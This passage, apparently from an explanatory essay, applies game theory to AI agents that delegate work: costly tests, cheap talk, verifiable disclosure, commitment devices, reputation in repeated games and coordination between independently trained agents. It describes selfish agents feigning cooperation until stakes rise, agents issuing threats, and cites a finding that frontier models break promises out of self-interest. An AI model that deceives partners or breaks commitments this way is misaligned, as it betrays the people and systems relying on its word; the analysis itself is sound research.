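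In Spence's job market, described earlier, any education requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two kinds of worker, and raising it within that range only hurts the high-productivity workers. The same is true of the delegation game if partners can choose how much testing to do. Suppose each unit of testing lowers a capable partner's payoff by 1 and a weak one's by 4, and the lead delegates only to partners that have done at least *x* units. Weak partners stay out if 4*x* is at least 3, and capable ones take part if *x* is at most 3, so any requirement from 0.75 to 3 separates them. Across that range, a capable partner's payoff falls from 2.25 to 0, while the lead's stays at 2.

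The intuitive criterion would select a requirement of 0.75 units. But a lead that has always asked for 2 units can hold beliefs of the kind Spence called self-confirming. Every partner that meets the requirement turns out to be capable, so the lead will see no evidence against its beliefs.

Now suppose weak partners get a tool that lets them produce convincing tests at a cost of 1, the same as capable partners pay. The lead then earns 0 in every equilibrium. To see why, imagine that it always delegates when it sees tests. A weak partner could earn 2 by attaching them, so it would leave them off only if the lead sometimes delegated without them too. There are two possibilities:

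- If every weak partner attaches tests, at most 40% of the partners with tests are capable, and the lead shouldn't delegate to them.
- If some weak partners leave tests off, the lead must be willing to delegate after both kinds of offer. It would then need a belief of at least 0.5 each time, but its beliefs have to average out to the prior of 0.4.

The lead also cannot always delegate when it sees no tests. If it did, no partner would supply tests, and the lead's belief would stay at 0.4, which is too low to justify delegating. So whatever the lead sees, it works alone at least some of the time. Working alone has a payoff of 0, and the lead would choose it only if delegating had an expected payoff of 0 or less.

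Tests may still carry some information. In one equilibrium, all capable partners and two thirds of weak ones attach them, which brings the lead's belief that a partner with tests is capable to exactly 0.5. The lead then delegates to one in three of the partners with tests. On average, the partners' gain from delegation equals what they spent on the tests, so everyone ends up with 0.

The same argument works whenever the weak partner's cost of imitation is below 3. In the separating equilibrium, the lead's gain stays at 2 as this cost falls from 4 to 3, then disappears as soon as the cost drops below 3.

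Something similar has happened to human freelancers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal with their bid. Before language models came into wide use, employers valued proposals tailored to the particular job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models came into wide use, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

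Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to simulate the same market without written signals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. They still ended up slightly better off, by less than 1%, because wages fell by 5%. The lead in the delegation game can't offset worse matches this way, because it can't offer a lower price to a partner it doubts. In a marketplace where agents bargain over pay, capable agents would probably bear more of the loss.

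*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to workers' histories instead. Those histories may be a poor substitute, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal and bid, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

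### Claims that cost nothing

A partner could also just say that it is capable. A message is *cheap talk* if it affects payoffs only through what the receiver does. In the delegation game, such a claim can't change the lead's decision. If "I am capable" won the job more often than "I am weak", both types would say it, so all the claims that partners actually make must win the job equally often. Because the lead's beliefs average 0.4, at least one of these claims leaves its belief at or below 0.4, which is too low to win the job, so none of them wins it. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that cheap talk can't change the receiver's decision whenever the sender always prefers the same one of two actions. Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages are unrelated to the sender's type and the receiver ignores them.

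Claims become credible once a weak partner has a reason to avoid the job. Suppose a partner that fails must return its payment of 3 and pay a penalty of 1. A weak partner then gets −1 from being hired, so it would rather admit it is weak, and the lead can believe either type's claim without testing it. This works only if the lead notices the failure and can collect the penalty.

Other partners fall between these cases, with interests close to the lead's but not identical. Crawford and Sobel analysed them in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a partner knows how many hours of computing time its job needs, anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The lead wants to grant exactly that many hours, but the partner wants 10 more as a safety margin. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the hours granted and the hours it wants.

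Exact reports can't be part of an equilibrium here. If the lead granted every request in full, the partner would ask for 10 hours too many, and if the lead subtracted 10 hours from each request, the partner would ask for 20 too many.

Limiting the partner to a rough report can keep it honest. Suppose it can say only "small", meaning under 30 hours, or "large". The lead grants the average of the reported range, which is 15 hours for a small job and 65 for a large one. A partner whose job needs exactly 30 hours would like 40, which is 25 away from either grant, so it doesn't mind which it gets. A partner with a 20-hour job would like 30. It can't ask for slightly more than 15, and saying "large" would get it 65, so it says "small" because 15 is closer to 30.

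On a scale from 0 to 1, let *d* be the extra amount the partner wants. Each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4*d*, so claims about large needs are the vaguest. Fitting *N* intervals into the scale requires

2*dN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

A difference of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.04 allows four, and 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or more, only one interval is possible, and the partner's message conveys no information. Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibria take this interval form under fairly general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof in a *Corrigendum* to the paper.

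A partner that wants work whatever its ability may still be believable about which work suits it. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer wants at most one. The seller knows what each is worth to the buyer and cares only about making a sale. If it says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Similarly, a lead with two open jobs should ignore a partner's claim to be good at both, but might believe its claim that it would do the first one better. Wolitzky doubts that this kind of equilibrium is robust. The seller is indifferent between the two messages, so even a slight private preference for selling one of the goods could decide what it says.

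Language models in the sender's position currently reveal much more than they would in equilibrium. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a number between 0 and 1, told them how much higher they wanted the receiver's action to be, and let them send a message. The study scored the messages from 0 for no information to 1 for full revelation. Averaged over seven of the models (the eighth too often broke the required format), the scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 across the levels of conflict, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium. Most of the time the models stated the true number plus the extra amount they wanted, which gained them nothing because a receiver that knows the extra amount can subtract it.

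A lead should rely on this cautiously. To correct for the exaggeration, it has to know how much extra the partner wants, and with an unfamiliar partner that is part of the hidden type. A request for 40 hours could come from a partner that needs 40 or from one that needs 30 and wants a margin. The models' openness also seems to be a habit rather than a limit on their ability. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference, but when the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. Models also seem less dependable about what they will do than about what they know, since *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

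### Evidence that a partner can withhold but not fake

Some claims come with proof. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a verifiable information game as one in which each type has a signal that only that type can send. A sender in such a game can keep quiet but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places verifiable information at the opposite end of a range from cheap talk.

Suppose an auditor has given each partner a score of 20, 40, 60 or 80, all equally common, and the lead assigns work in proportion to the score it expects. If nobody shows a score, the lead expects 50, so partners with 60 or 80 do better by showing theirs. The lead then expects an average of 30 from those who stay silent, so partners with 40 show theirs too. Only partners with 20 remain silent, and the lead can infer their score. Economists call this *unravelling*. In the delegation game, unravelling gives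 a better result than tests do. If a capable partner can prove its ability at no cost, it keeps the full 3, the lead earns 2, and a lead that ignored the proof would act against its own interest.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace the result to work by Milgrom and Grossman in 1981 and review the conditions under which it fails, one of which is that disclosure lowers the discloser's payoff. If showing a score lowers a partner's payoff by 15 in the example above, partners with scores of 80 and 60 still disclose, but a partner with 40 would get only 25. It gets 30 by staying silent, because it is then assumed to have a score of 30, so unravelling stops halfway.

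Partners that stay silent also benefit when the lead doesn't know whether they have any proof to show. Suppose eight in ten partners are capable but only half of those have had an audit. If a partner stays silent, the lead's belief that it is capable is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. The lead therefore delegates, and weak partners get work because it can't distinguish them from capable partners that haven't been audited.

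DiGiovanni and Clifton focus on a further problem, that proving one thing may reveal another. In their example, adapted from work on the causes of war, one country proposes a division of territory to another without knowing whether the other's army is strong. A strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely enough to be strong, then in the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium the two go to war whenever the second is strong. An AI agent that reveals its full instructions to prove its competence runs a similar risk, because they may include the lowest price it would accept.

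### Disclosure on conditions

The strong country would admit inspectors if it could be sure that nobody would exploit what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can arrange this. Each player submits a "device" that takes the other players' devices as input and determines who learns the player's type and which action the player takes. If everyone has submitted the expected device, the devices that support their main result reveal each player's type to all and carry out the agreed outcome. If a player has submitted a different device, the others reveal nothing to that player, share information among themselves, and punish the player.

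In the war example, the second country's device would reveal that country's strength only if the other country had submitted a device committed to accepting a fair division and not exploiting the weak point.

They prove that the payoffs possible in equilibrium are exactly those that meet two conditions. First, some joint plan, possibly a random one, can produce them. Second, every type of every player expects at least as much as it could get if the others joined to hold its payoff down while keeping their own types secret. Efficient outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, can occur in equilibrium whenever they meet the second condition. Results like this, which show that a wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium, are called *folk theorems*.

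An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges covered devices that could choose actions but not reveal types. It also required that no type would gain from being mistaken for another. In some bargaining problems, no efficient outcome meets that condition. Verified disclosure makes the condition unnecessary because a player can no longer pretend to be another type.

The solution concept here is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Players submit their devices simultaneously and are bound by them, so they need no further incentive to carry out a punishment. In effect, the assumption of commitment replaces sequential rationality. This assumption is demanding. Players must be able to read one another's devices, trust that the devices control behaviour, and prove their own exact types. They also need a shared source of random numbers.

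DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version for computer programs that simulate one another. A program that cooperates only after checking that its counterpart would cooperate, which in turn checks the first program, could run forever. Theirs avoids this by disclosing and cooperating unconditionally with a small probability ε, using the shared random numbers so that all copies do so together. The price is that a cheat can occasionally profit, by at most

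*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. For ε = 0.01 that is about 2% of *u*.

They say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency this requires. An agent that shares its source code may reveal its private information along with its strategy. They suggest placing copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they can inspect each other's code, report only what the devices permit, and lose everything if they try to send out more. Commitments encoded in a neural network's weights are even harder to read, and agents from developers that never coordinated may not recognise each other's devices.

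### Three jobs with the same partner

Spence left reputation out of the job-market model, reasoning that people look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. An agent that works repeatedly with the same lead might have enough interactions to do so.

Suppose the lead and a partner will do exactly three jobs together. On each job, they choose at the same time whether to do their full share (cooperate) or cut corners (defect). If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*: on a single job, each agent always gets more by defecting, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Both therefore defect on the third job. Nothing they do on the second job can change that, so they defect there too, and for the same reason on the first. Each gets a total of 3, when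 cooperating on all three jobs would have given each 9.

People in experiments often cooperate anyway, at least for a while. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explained this by adding a small doubt about one player's type. In the three-job example, suppose the partner plays *tit-for-tat* with probability *q*. Such a partner cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the lead did in the round before. Otherwise the partner is selfish and cares only about its own payoffs. If *q* is at least 1/3, the following is an equilibrium:

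- A selfish partner cooperates in round 1 and defects in rounds 2 and 3.
- The lead cooperates in rounds 1 and 2 and defects in round 3.
- If the partner defects in round 1, the lead concludes that it is selfish and defects from then on.

A selfish partner does best by pretending to be cooperative for exactly one round, which gets it 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. If it defected at once, it would get 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If it cooperated for two rounds, it would get 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, because the lead defects in the last round anyway.

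The lead always defects in round 3, which leaves it four plans to compare. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Lead's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against a selfish partner | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, D | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 6*q* |
| C, D, D | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 3*q* |
| D, C, D | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 3*q* |
| D, D, D | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 6 |

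The first plan is at least as good as the others when 4 + 6*q* ≥ 6 and 4 + 6*q* ≥ 5 + 3*q*. Both conditions reduce to *q* ≥ 1/3.

The third part of the equilibrium is an off-path belief, namely what the lead believes if its partner defects in round 1. Neither type does this in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine the belief. But a tit-for-tat player never defects first, so the lead infers that a partner who does must be the other type.

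Hidden information helps the lead in this game, although it hurt the lead in the delegation game. A lead that could see its partner's type would get 10 from a tit-for-tat player and 3 from a selfish one, an average of 3 + 7*q*. That is less than the 4 + 6*q* it gets without knowing, because a selfish partner cooperates in round 1 only if the lead doesn't know its type.

### Longer games

Kreps and colleagues proved that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on *q* and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. A long enough game therefore consists almost entirely of cooperation, however small *q* is.

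The proof starts from the fact that both players defect until the end once the partner's selfishness is common knowledge. A selfish partner can therefore gain from dropping its pretence only once. The lead can cooperate until the partner first defects, then defect for good. This strategy risks at most one bad round and, with probability *q*, brings cooperation for the rest of the game, so its expected benefit grows with the number of rounds left. A selfish partner that copies tit-for-tat gets a payoff within a fixed amount of the lead's, so its benefit from pretending grows too. With enough rounds left, that benefit exceeds the one-time gain from defecting.

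With the payoffs used here, a selfish partner is certain to behave like a tit-for-tat player as long as more than 2 + 5/*q* rounds remain, which is 52 rounds for *q* = 0.1. The bound is loose, since it gives 17 rounds for *q* = 1/3, but the partner in the example already cooperates with three rounds left.

Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which cooperation survives even though the lead knows that the partner is selfish, because the partner isn't sure that the lead knows. The partner keeps pretending to be cooperative in the hope of fooling the lead, and the lead goes along with the pretence because it profits too. Cooperation collapses only if the partner's selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

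In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in the laboratory and concluded that it predicts play well. Their experiment does not show whether language models respond to tit-for-tat as people do.

### Which odd type?

This cooperation depends on the particular unusual type that the lead thinks its partner might be, and Kreps and colleagues showed that a different type may not sustain it. Suppose the lead thinks its partner might be friendly, meaning that it enjoys mutual cooperation and would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. If everyone knows that the lead has ordinary payoffs, this possibility produces no cooperation. The lead is sure to defect in the last round, so even a friendly partner defects then to protect itself, and, as before, the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. If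 each side thinks the other might be friendly, an equilibrium with long cooperation exists, but so does one in which both always defect.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) turned this into a general objection in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. They showed that a theorist can support almost any outcome of a long game by choosing a suitable odd type, even if that type's probability is arbitrarily small. In the prisoner's dilemma, these outcomes include every pair of average payoffs that leaves both players better off than mutual defection.

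Some of those outcomes are much worse for one agent than for the other. Suppose each agent is almost certainly selfish but may be of a type that follows a fixed pattern, in which the lead always does its full share and the partner cuts corners on every second job. If either agent departs from the pattern, this type defects for the rest of the game. Under the pattern, the lead averages 1.5 per round and the partner 3.5. In a long enough game, a selfish lead will follow the pattern until near the end, because once it departs from it, it can expect only 1 per round.

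Fudenberg and Maskin answered their own objection: someone willing to say which kinds of irrationality are plausible can still judge an equilibrium by the type it needs. Tit-for-tat does well by that standard because it is simple and, as Kreps and colleagues point out, won the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for prisoner's dilemma strategies. The result of Kreps and colleagues also holds in every sequential equilibrium once a player might be a tit-for-tat type, whereas Fudenberg and Maskin construct one suitable equilibrium for each irrational type.

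The reply is stronger for software than for people. A developer can build an agent that cooperates when its partner does and release thousands of copies, and a marketplace can test how many of its agents behave that way. The odd type and its probability would then be facts about a population. But the agents the marketplace finds may not play tit-for-tat, and an agent trained to comply with every request would invite exploitation instead.

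### Good conduct as imitation

Both types of partner are certain to cooperate in round 1 of the three-job game, so the lead learns nothing from seeing its partner cooperate, and Bayes' rule leaves its belief at *q*. The lead can first learn something about its partner's type from round 2, and by then a selfish partner has already taken its 4. The same problem is larger in long games. With *q* = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds to play, the lead's belief would still be 0.1 after 900 rounds of unbroken cooperation, because a selfish partner would have cooperated in those rounds too.

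This limits what a work history can prove. Code that runs is good evidence of ability, because a weak partner couldn't have produced it. Fair dealing is weaker evidence about aims, because a selfish partner could have dealt fairly too. If a lead starts a new partner on small jobs and moves it to large ones based on its conduct, a selfish partner has a reason to behave until the large job arrives. A partner's conduct reveals its aims when it has nothing left to gain from pretending, for example on the last job of a contract that it knows nobody will renew.

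## Choosing the same equilibrium as an unfamiliar partner

Two agents can know everything about each other's abilities and aims and still fail to work together. Suppose a lead and its partner share a map and refer to each square by its row and column numbers, in either order. Each earns 1 if they use the same order and 0 if they don't.

| | Partner: row first | Partner: column first |
|---|---|---|
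| Lead: row first | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Lead: column first | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents put the row first, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. Both putting the column first is another. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks an order at random, and they match half the time. All three are perfect Bayesian equilibria under any definition of the term. The intuitive criterion can't narrow them down, because the agents have no hidden types and send no messages.

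A developer who trains an agent only with copies of itself may never notice the problem, because the agent will always match its copies. If a second developer does the same, and each training run settles on an order at random, the two agents have an even chance of misreading every square on the map.

### The email game

The agents could try to agree on an equilibrium by talking first, but the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that this can fail if messages sometimes get lost. A simplified version of his "electronic mail game" goes as follows.

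Agents A and B each decide whether to launch an update or hold. Holding gives an agent a payoff of 0. Launching gives it 3 if the system is ready and the other agent also launches, and -5 otherwise. The system is ready with probability 0.5, and only A can see whether it is. If it were common knowledge that the system was ready, both agents launching would be an equilibrium.

When the system is ready, A's mail program automatically sends B a message. B's program automatically confirms it, A's program confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability 0.01, and the exchange ends at the first loss, after 100 messages on average. Each agent then sees how many messages its own program sent. In every equilibrium, both agents hold no matter how many that was. The proof works upwards from zero:

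1. If A's program sent nothing, the system isn't ready, so A holds.
2. If B's program sent nothing, either the system isn't ready (probability 0.5) or it is ready and A's message got lost (0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005). The system is about 99% likely not to be ready, so B holds.
3. If A's program sent one message, either that message got lost (0.01) or B's confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that A's own message got lost is therefore about 50.25%, and in that case B's program sent nothing and B holds. Launching is worth at most 0.4975 × 3 − 0.5025 × 5, or about −1.02, so A holds.
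4. If B's program sent one message, either that message got lost, in which case A holds by step 3, or A's next one did. The odds are the same as before, so B holds.

The argument continues this way for any number of messages. Making the messages more reliable doesn't help, because if each one gets lost with probability ε, the chance that an agent's own last message was the lost one is 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than half.

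Rubinstein regarded this as a paradox, since people who had seen a long run of confirmations would surely go ahead. The result also depends on the confirmations. Suppose A's program sends a single message and B's never replies. Then there is an equilibrium in which A launches whenever the system is ready and B launches whenever the message arrives. Launching gives A an expected payoff of 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 5 = 2.92. Both agents holding is still an equilibrium, but whoever designs the agents' protocol can make the better one possible by leaving out the confirmations.

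### Agreeing on equilibria and priors in advance

Developers whose agents will meet could also choose conventions for them beforehand. Agreeing on what a good joint result is isn't enough, because several pairs of strategies may achieve it, and a strategy from one pair may do badly with a strategy from another. Repeated interaction makes this worse. For example, one developer may build an agent that takes turns at the better job and punishes any partner that doesn't, while another may build one that evens out total earnings and punishes departures from that. Each agent would cooperate with agents like itself, but the two might spend their time punishing each other.

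A similar difficulty arises when the agents assume different priors. In the delegation game, the lead believes that a partner is capable with probability 0.4. Suppose the partner's developer assumed that everyone puts this probability at 0.6. With that prior, delegating without seeing tests gives the lead an expected payoff of 1, so there is an equilibrium in which no partner attaches tests and the lead delegates anyway. A capable partner playing this equilibrium attaches no tests. The lead, playing the separating equilibrium for a prior of 0.4, concludes that the partner is weak and works alone. Each follows an equilibrium of the game it believes it is playing, but they lose a job worth 5 to the lead and 3 to the partner.

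The losses could be much larger if one agent can threaten another. Suppose the target would lose 4 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. The target gives in only if it thinks the threat is genuine with probability at least 0.4. If the threatening agent thinks the target's probability is 0.5 when it is 0.3, the threatening agent may commit to a threat that the target then ignores. With a common prior, the threatening agent would have foreseen the refusal and had no reason to make the threat.

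Developers might reduce this risk by agreeing on a rule for computing a prior from records both agents can see. Averaging priors that the agents report themselves would be less safe, because a target gains by understating how seriously it takes threats. Developers could also limit the agreement to the highest-stakes encounters, which would be easier to negotiate than an agreement covering everything the agents do.

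One can object that selecting equilibria and priors is only part of the more basic problem of not knowing one's partner. If the lead could predict what its partner would do, it could choose the best response without needing an equilibrium. Theories of selection may also lead developers to build agents that do well only with partners that choose optimally, which real partners often won't do.

I think this objection is right about what makes the problem hard, but prediction doesn't remove the circularity when both agents try it.

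If A's model of B includes B's model of A, A needs a belief about itself, and the regress that Harsanyi faced returns. His solution still works without a common prior. We can list the possible states of the world, including the contents of both agents' memories, and give each agent its own probabilities over them. The agents can disagree about how likely each state is, but their lists of possible states must be compatible.

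### Ad hoc teamwork

*Ad hoc teamwork* is the study of agents that have to help partners without any prior coordination, and most of its methods start from a model of the partner. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy turned the list of black-box programs described earlier into an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination (HBA). It has three steps, which the agent repeats at every move:

1. Update the probability of each type θ on the list, given the history *H*: Pr(θ | *H*) = *L*(*H* | θ) *P*(θ) / Σ *L*(*H* | θ′) *P*(θ′). *P* is the agent's prior and *L* measures how well a type fits the history.
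2. Work out the expected payoff of each available action *a*: *E*(*a* | *H*) = Σ Pr(θ | *H*) Σ π(*b* | *H*, θ) *Q*(*a*, *b* | *H*). Here π is the probability that type θ takes action *b*. *Q* is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of acting optimally from then on, averaged over the states that might follow.
3. Take the action with the highest expected payoff, choosing at random among ties.

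HBA needs no separate rule for when to experiment, because in step 2 the agent considers what it would learn from each action and counts useful information as part of the action's value. However, computing time grows exponentially with the number of moves the agent looks ahead.

Albrecht and colleagues analyse three ways to measure fit. The usual one multiplies the probabilities that a type assigned to each of the partner's past actions. If the partner's type is fixed and on the list, and every listed type has a nonzero prior probability, the agent's predictions eventually become correct. The agent may still never identify the type. For example, two types might both cooperate as long as the lead does and differ only in how readily they retaliate after a defection. A lead that always cooperates will predict either type perfectly without learning which one its partner is.

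Multiplying the probabilities that each type assigns to the observed actions fails if the partner changes type. Suppose one type always does A, another always does B, and the partner switches between them at random. Once the agent has seen both actions, each type has a product of zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Adding the probabilities instead lets the agent learn how often each type occurs. But addition can give wrong beliefs when types overlap. If the partner always does A, and the list also includes a type that picks A or B with equal probability, the sum gives the true type a probability of only 2/3, however long they play. Albrecht and colleagues prove that addition gives correct beliefs if, in the long run, no two types choose the same action and no type randomises.

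The third measure handles several partners whose types are linked, such as two partners that are never of the same type. It multiplies across partners at each move and then adds over time. Its computing time grows exponentially with the number of partners.

### Priors and wrong lists

An agent's prior can affect its payoffs long after it has identified its partner's type, because the prior influences the agent's first moves and the partner adapts to those. Albrecht and colleagues found this in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each, using ten methods of setting the prior. In their main set-up, the partner's true type was always on the agent's list, and HBA often found it within three to five rounds. The agent's payoff was consistently higher when its prior favoured types from which it could earn a lot. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the prior's effect and sometimes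 increased it.

An agent can succeed even if its list of possible partner types doesn't include the partner's true type. Suppose the partner alternates left, right, left, right, and the agent's task is to match it once. The agent's list has two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Both types go right on the second move, as the partner does, so the agent finishes the task by then. If the list instead has only a type that alternates starting with right, the agent expects to match its partner on every move but always makes the opposite choice, so it never finishes.

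Albrecht and colleagues call a list "critical" if it can trap the agent in this way. If the list isn't critical and the agent takes only actions it might have taken had it known the true types, it is as likely to finish the task as an agent that does know them, provided it doesn't discount later success. Under the stronger condition that the process under the agent's beliefs matches the process under full knowledge, transition by transition, the two agents are also equally likely to finish by any given deadline. As a practical safeguard, the list can include a model that learns to fit the partner when none of the fixed programs does.

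### What ad hoc teamwork leaves out of the equilibrium

HBA keeps Bayes' rule and the best response for one agent, but drops the requirement that the partner's behaviour be a best response too.

| | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | HBA |
|---|---|---|
| A type is | Private information, such as ability and aims | A complete program for behaving |
| The partner's behaviour | Must be a best response to the lead's strategy | Comes from the list, whether or not it serves the partner |
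| The prior | Common to all players | The agent's own |
| After a move that no type would make | The assessment still specifies a belief | The usual update is undefined |
| The result | Strategies and beliefs for the whole game | An action for the current history |

The two approaches can agree. If the list contains exactly the partner's possible types, each with its equilibrium strategy, and the agent uses the common prior, HBA plays a best response in that equilibrium as long as play stays on the equilibrium path.

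HBA departs from perfect Bayesian equilibrium when both agents use it. Suppose that in the map game each agent's list contains "always row first" and "always column first", with equal probability. In round 1 the lead puts the row first and the partner puts the column first. Each concludes that the other never changes, and switches to match it. They mismatch again in round 2, and now neither type on either agent's list fits the other's behavior. An equilibrium would rule out these beliefs, because each agent's model of the other has to match what the other actually does, but it wouldn't determine which order the agents should use.

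### Recognising a teammate with a language model

Language models can be used to identify the partner's type. In *RECOLLAB*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) tested this in the game Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and serve soup together. They trained five types of teammate by rewarding different habits, such as filling pots or fetching plates, and trained a matching partner policy for each type. The controlled cook watched its teammate for the first 20 of 400 time steps. GPT-5 then read a summary of the teammate's behaviour, compared it with a profile of each type, and chose one of the five policies for the rest of the game. In the full version, called ReCollab, GPT-5 also saw the five most similar examples from a database of earlier games.

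The table shows the share of teammates identified correctly in each of three kitchens, with the average score in brackets. PLASTIC is an established method that updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without examples | 66% (103) | 39% (150) | 35% (66) |
| ReCollab | 92% (121) | 77% (182) | 96% (146) |
| PLASTIC | 81% (119) | 69% (201) | 58% (134) |
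| Logistic regression | 96% (130) | 69% (201) | 81% (140) |
| True type known from the start | (188) | (272) | (188) |

GPT-5 needed the examples, and even with them it did little better overall than logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Better identification didn't always lead to better teamwork. In Asymmetric Advantage, ReCollab recognised more teammates than PLASTIC but scored lower, although scores varied a good deal between runs. All the teammates were of types already on the system's list, so the experiment doesn't test how it would do with a stranger of an unlisted type.

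An exact Bayesian update also needs a full model of the environment. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a neural network on past games to estimate the probabilities of known teams and tasks. The agent does not need to see its teammates' actions or the full state of the game, and it can work in grid worlds with nearly a million states.

### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

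An agent can try to avoid relying on a convention instead of guessing its partner's. Researchers call the task of cooperating with independently trained partners at first meeting *zero-shot coordination*. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train with their own copies settle on one of the nine, and two such agents from separate runs will match about one time in nine. The tenth lever has a lower reward, but it is the only one that both strangers can single out.

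Their method, *other-play*, finds this lever by training an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game under different labels. Formally, it chooses the joint strategy π that maximises the average of

*J*(π¹, φ(π²))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged, where *J* is the team's payoff. A strategy that depends on calling one lever "number three" does badly, because the copy's number three may be another lever. Hu and colleagues present other-play as an equilibrium among designers: if one uses it, the other can do no better than to use it as well.

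Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several incompatible strategies can maximise the average equally well, and that other-play doesn't reliably choose the same one each time. They prove that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as they formalise it. But zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they conclude that the formal problem fails to capture its aim. In the map game, neither order stands out, so other-play gives the agents only an even chance of choosing the same one.

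Off-belief learning (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, while expecting everyone to follow the new policy π₁ from now on. If π₀ acts at random, the agent infers nothing about a partner's private information from its choices beyond the facts they disclose. For a given π₀ and a fixed degree of randomness in the agent's choices, the method has only one solution, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy.

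"Off-Belief Learning" tests its method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour and rank. Experienced players read more into a hint than it states, so "this card is green" may also mean "play it now". An off-belief agent with a random π₀ interprets past moves as if they were made at random, so it learns only that the card is green, but it still expects its partner to act sensibly on such facts. Paired with a copy of itself, it averaged 20.92, a measure of how well players can do without conventions.

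The method deliberately violates belief consistency, because the agent derives its beliefs from π₀ and not from the strategies in use. Some of the lost inferences can be recovered if a second agent interprets actions as coming from the first, a third as coming from the second, and so on. If this process reaches a policy that no longer changes, beliefs again match the strategies in use, and Hu and colleagues prove that the policy is then approximately a subgame perfect equilibrium.

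### Language models without an agreed convention

Both methods predate language-model agents, which already share a good deal of knowledge when they first meet. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether that knowledge is enough for coordination in nine small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess adds 10 to the team's score and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can signal without a deduction by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which deducts 5. If they have not agreed on what the light means, the best plan is to remove the wall for a certain total of 5.

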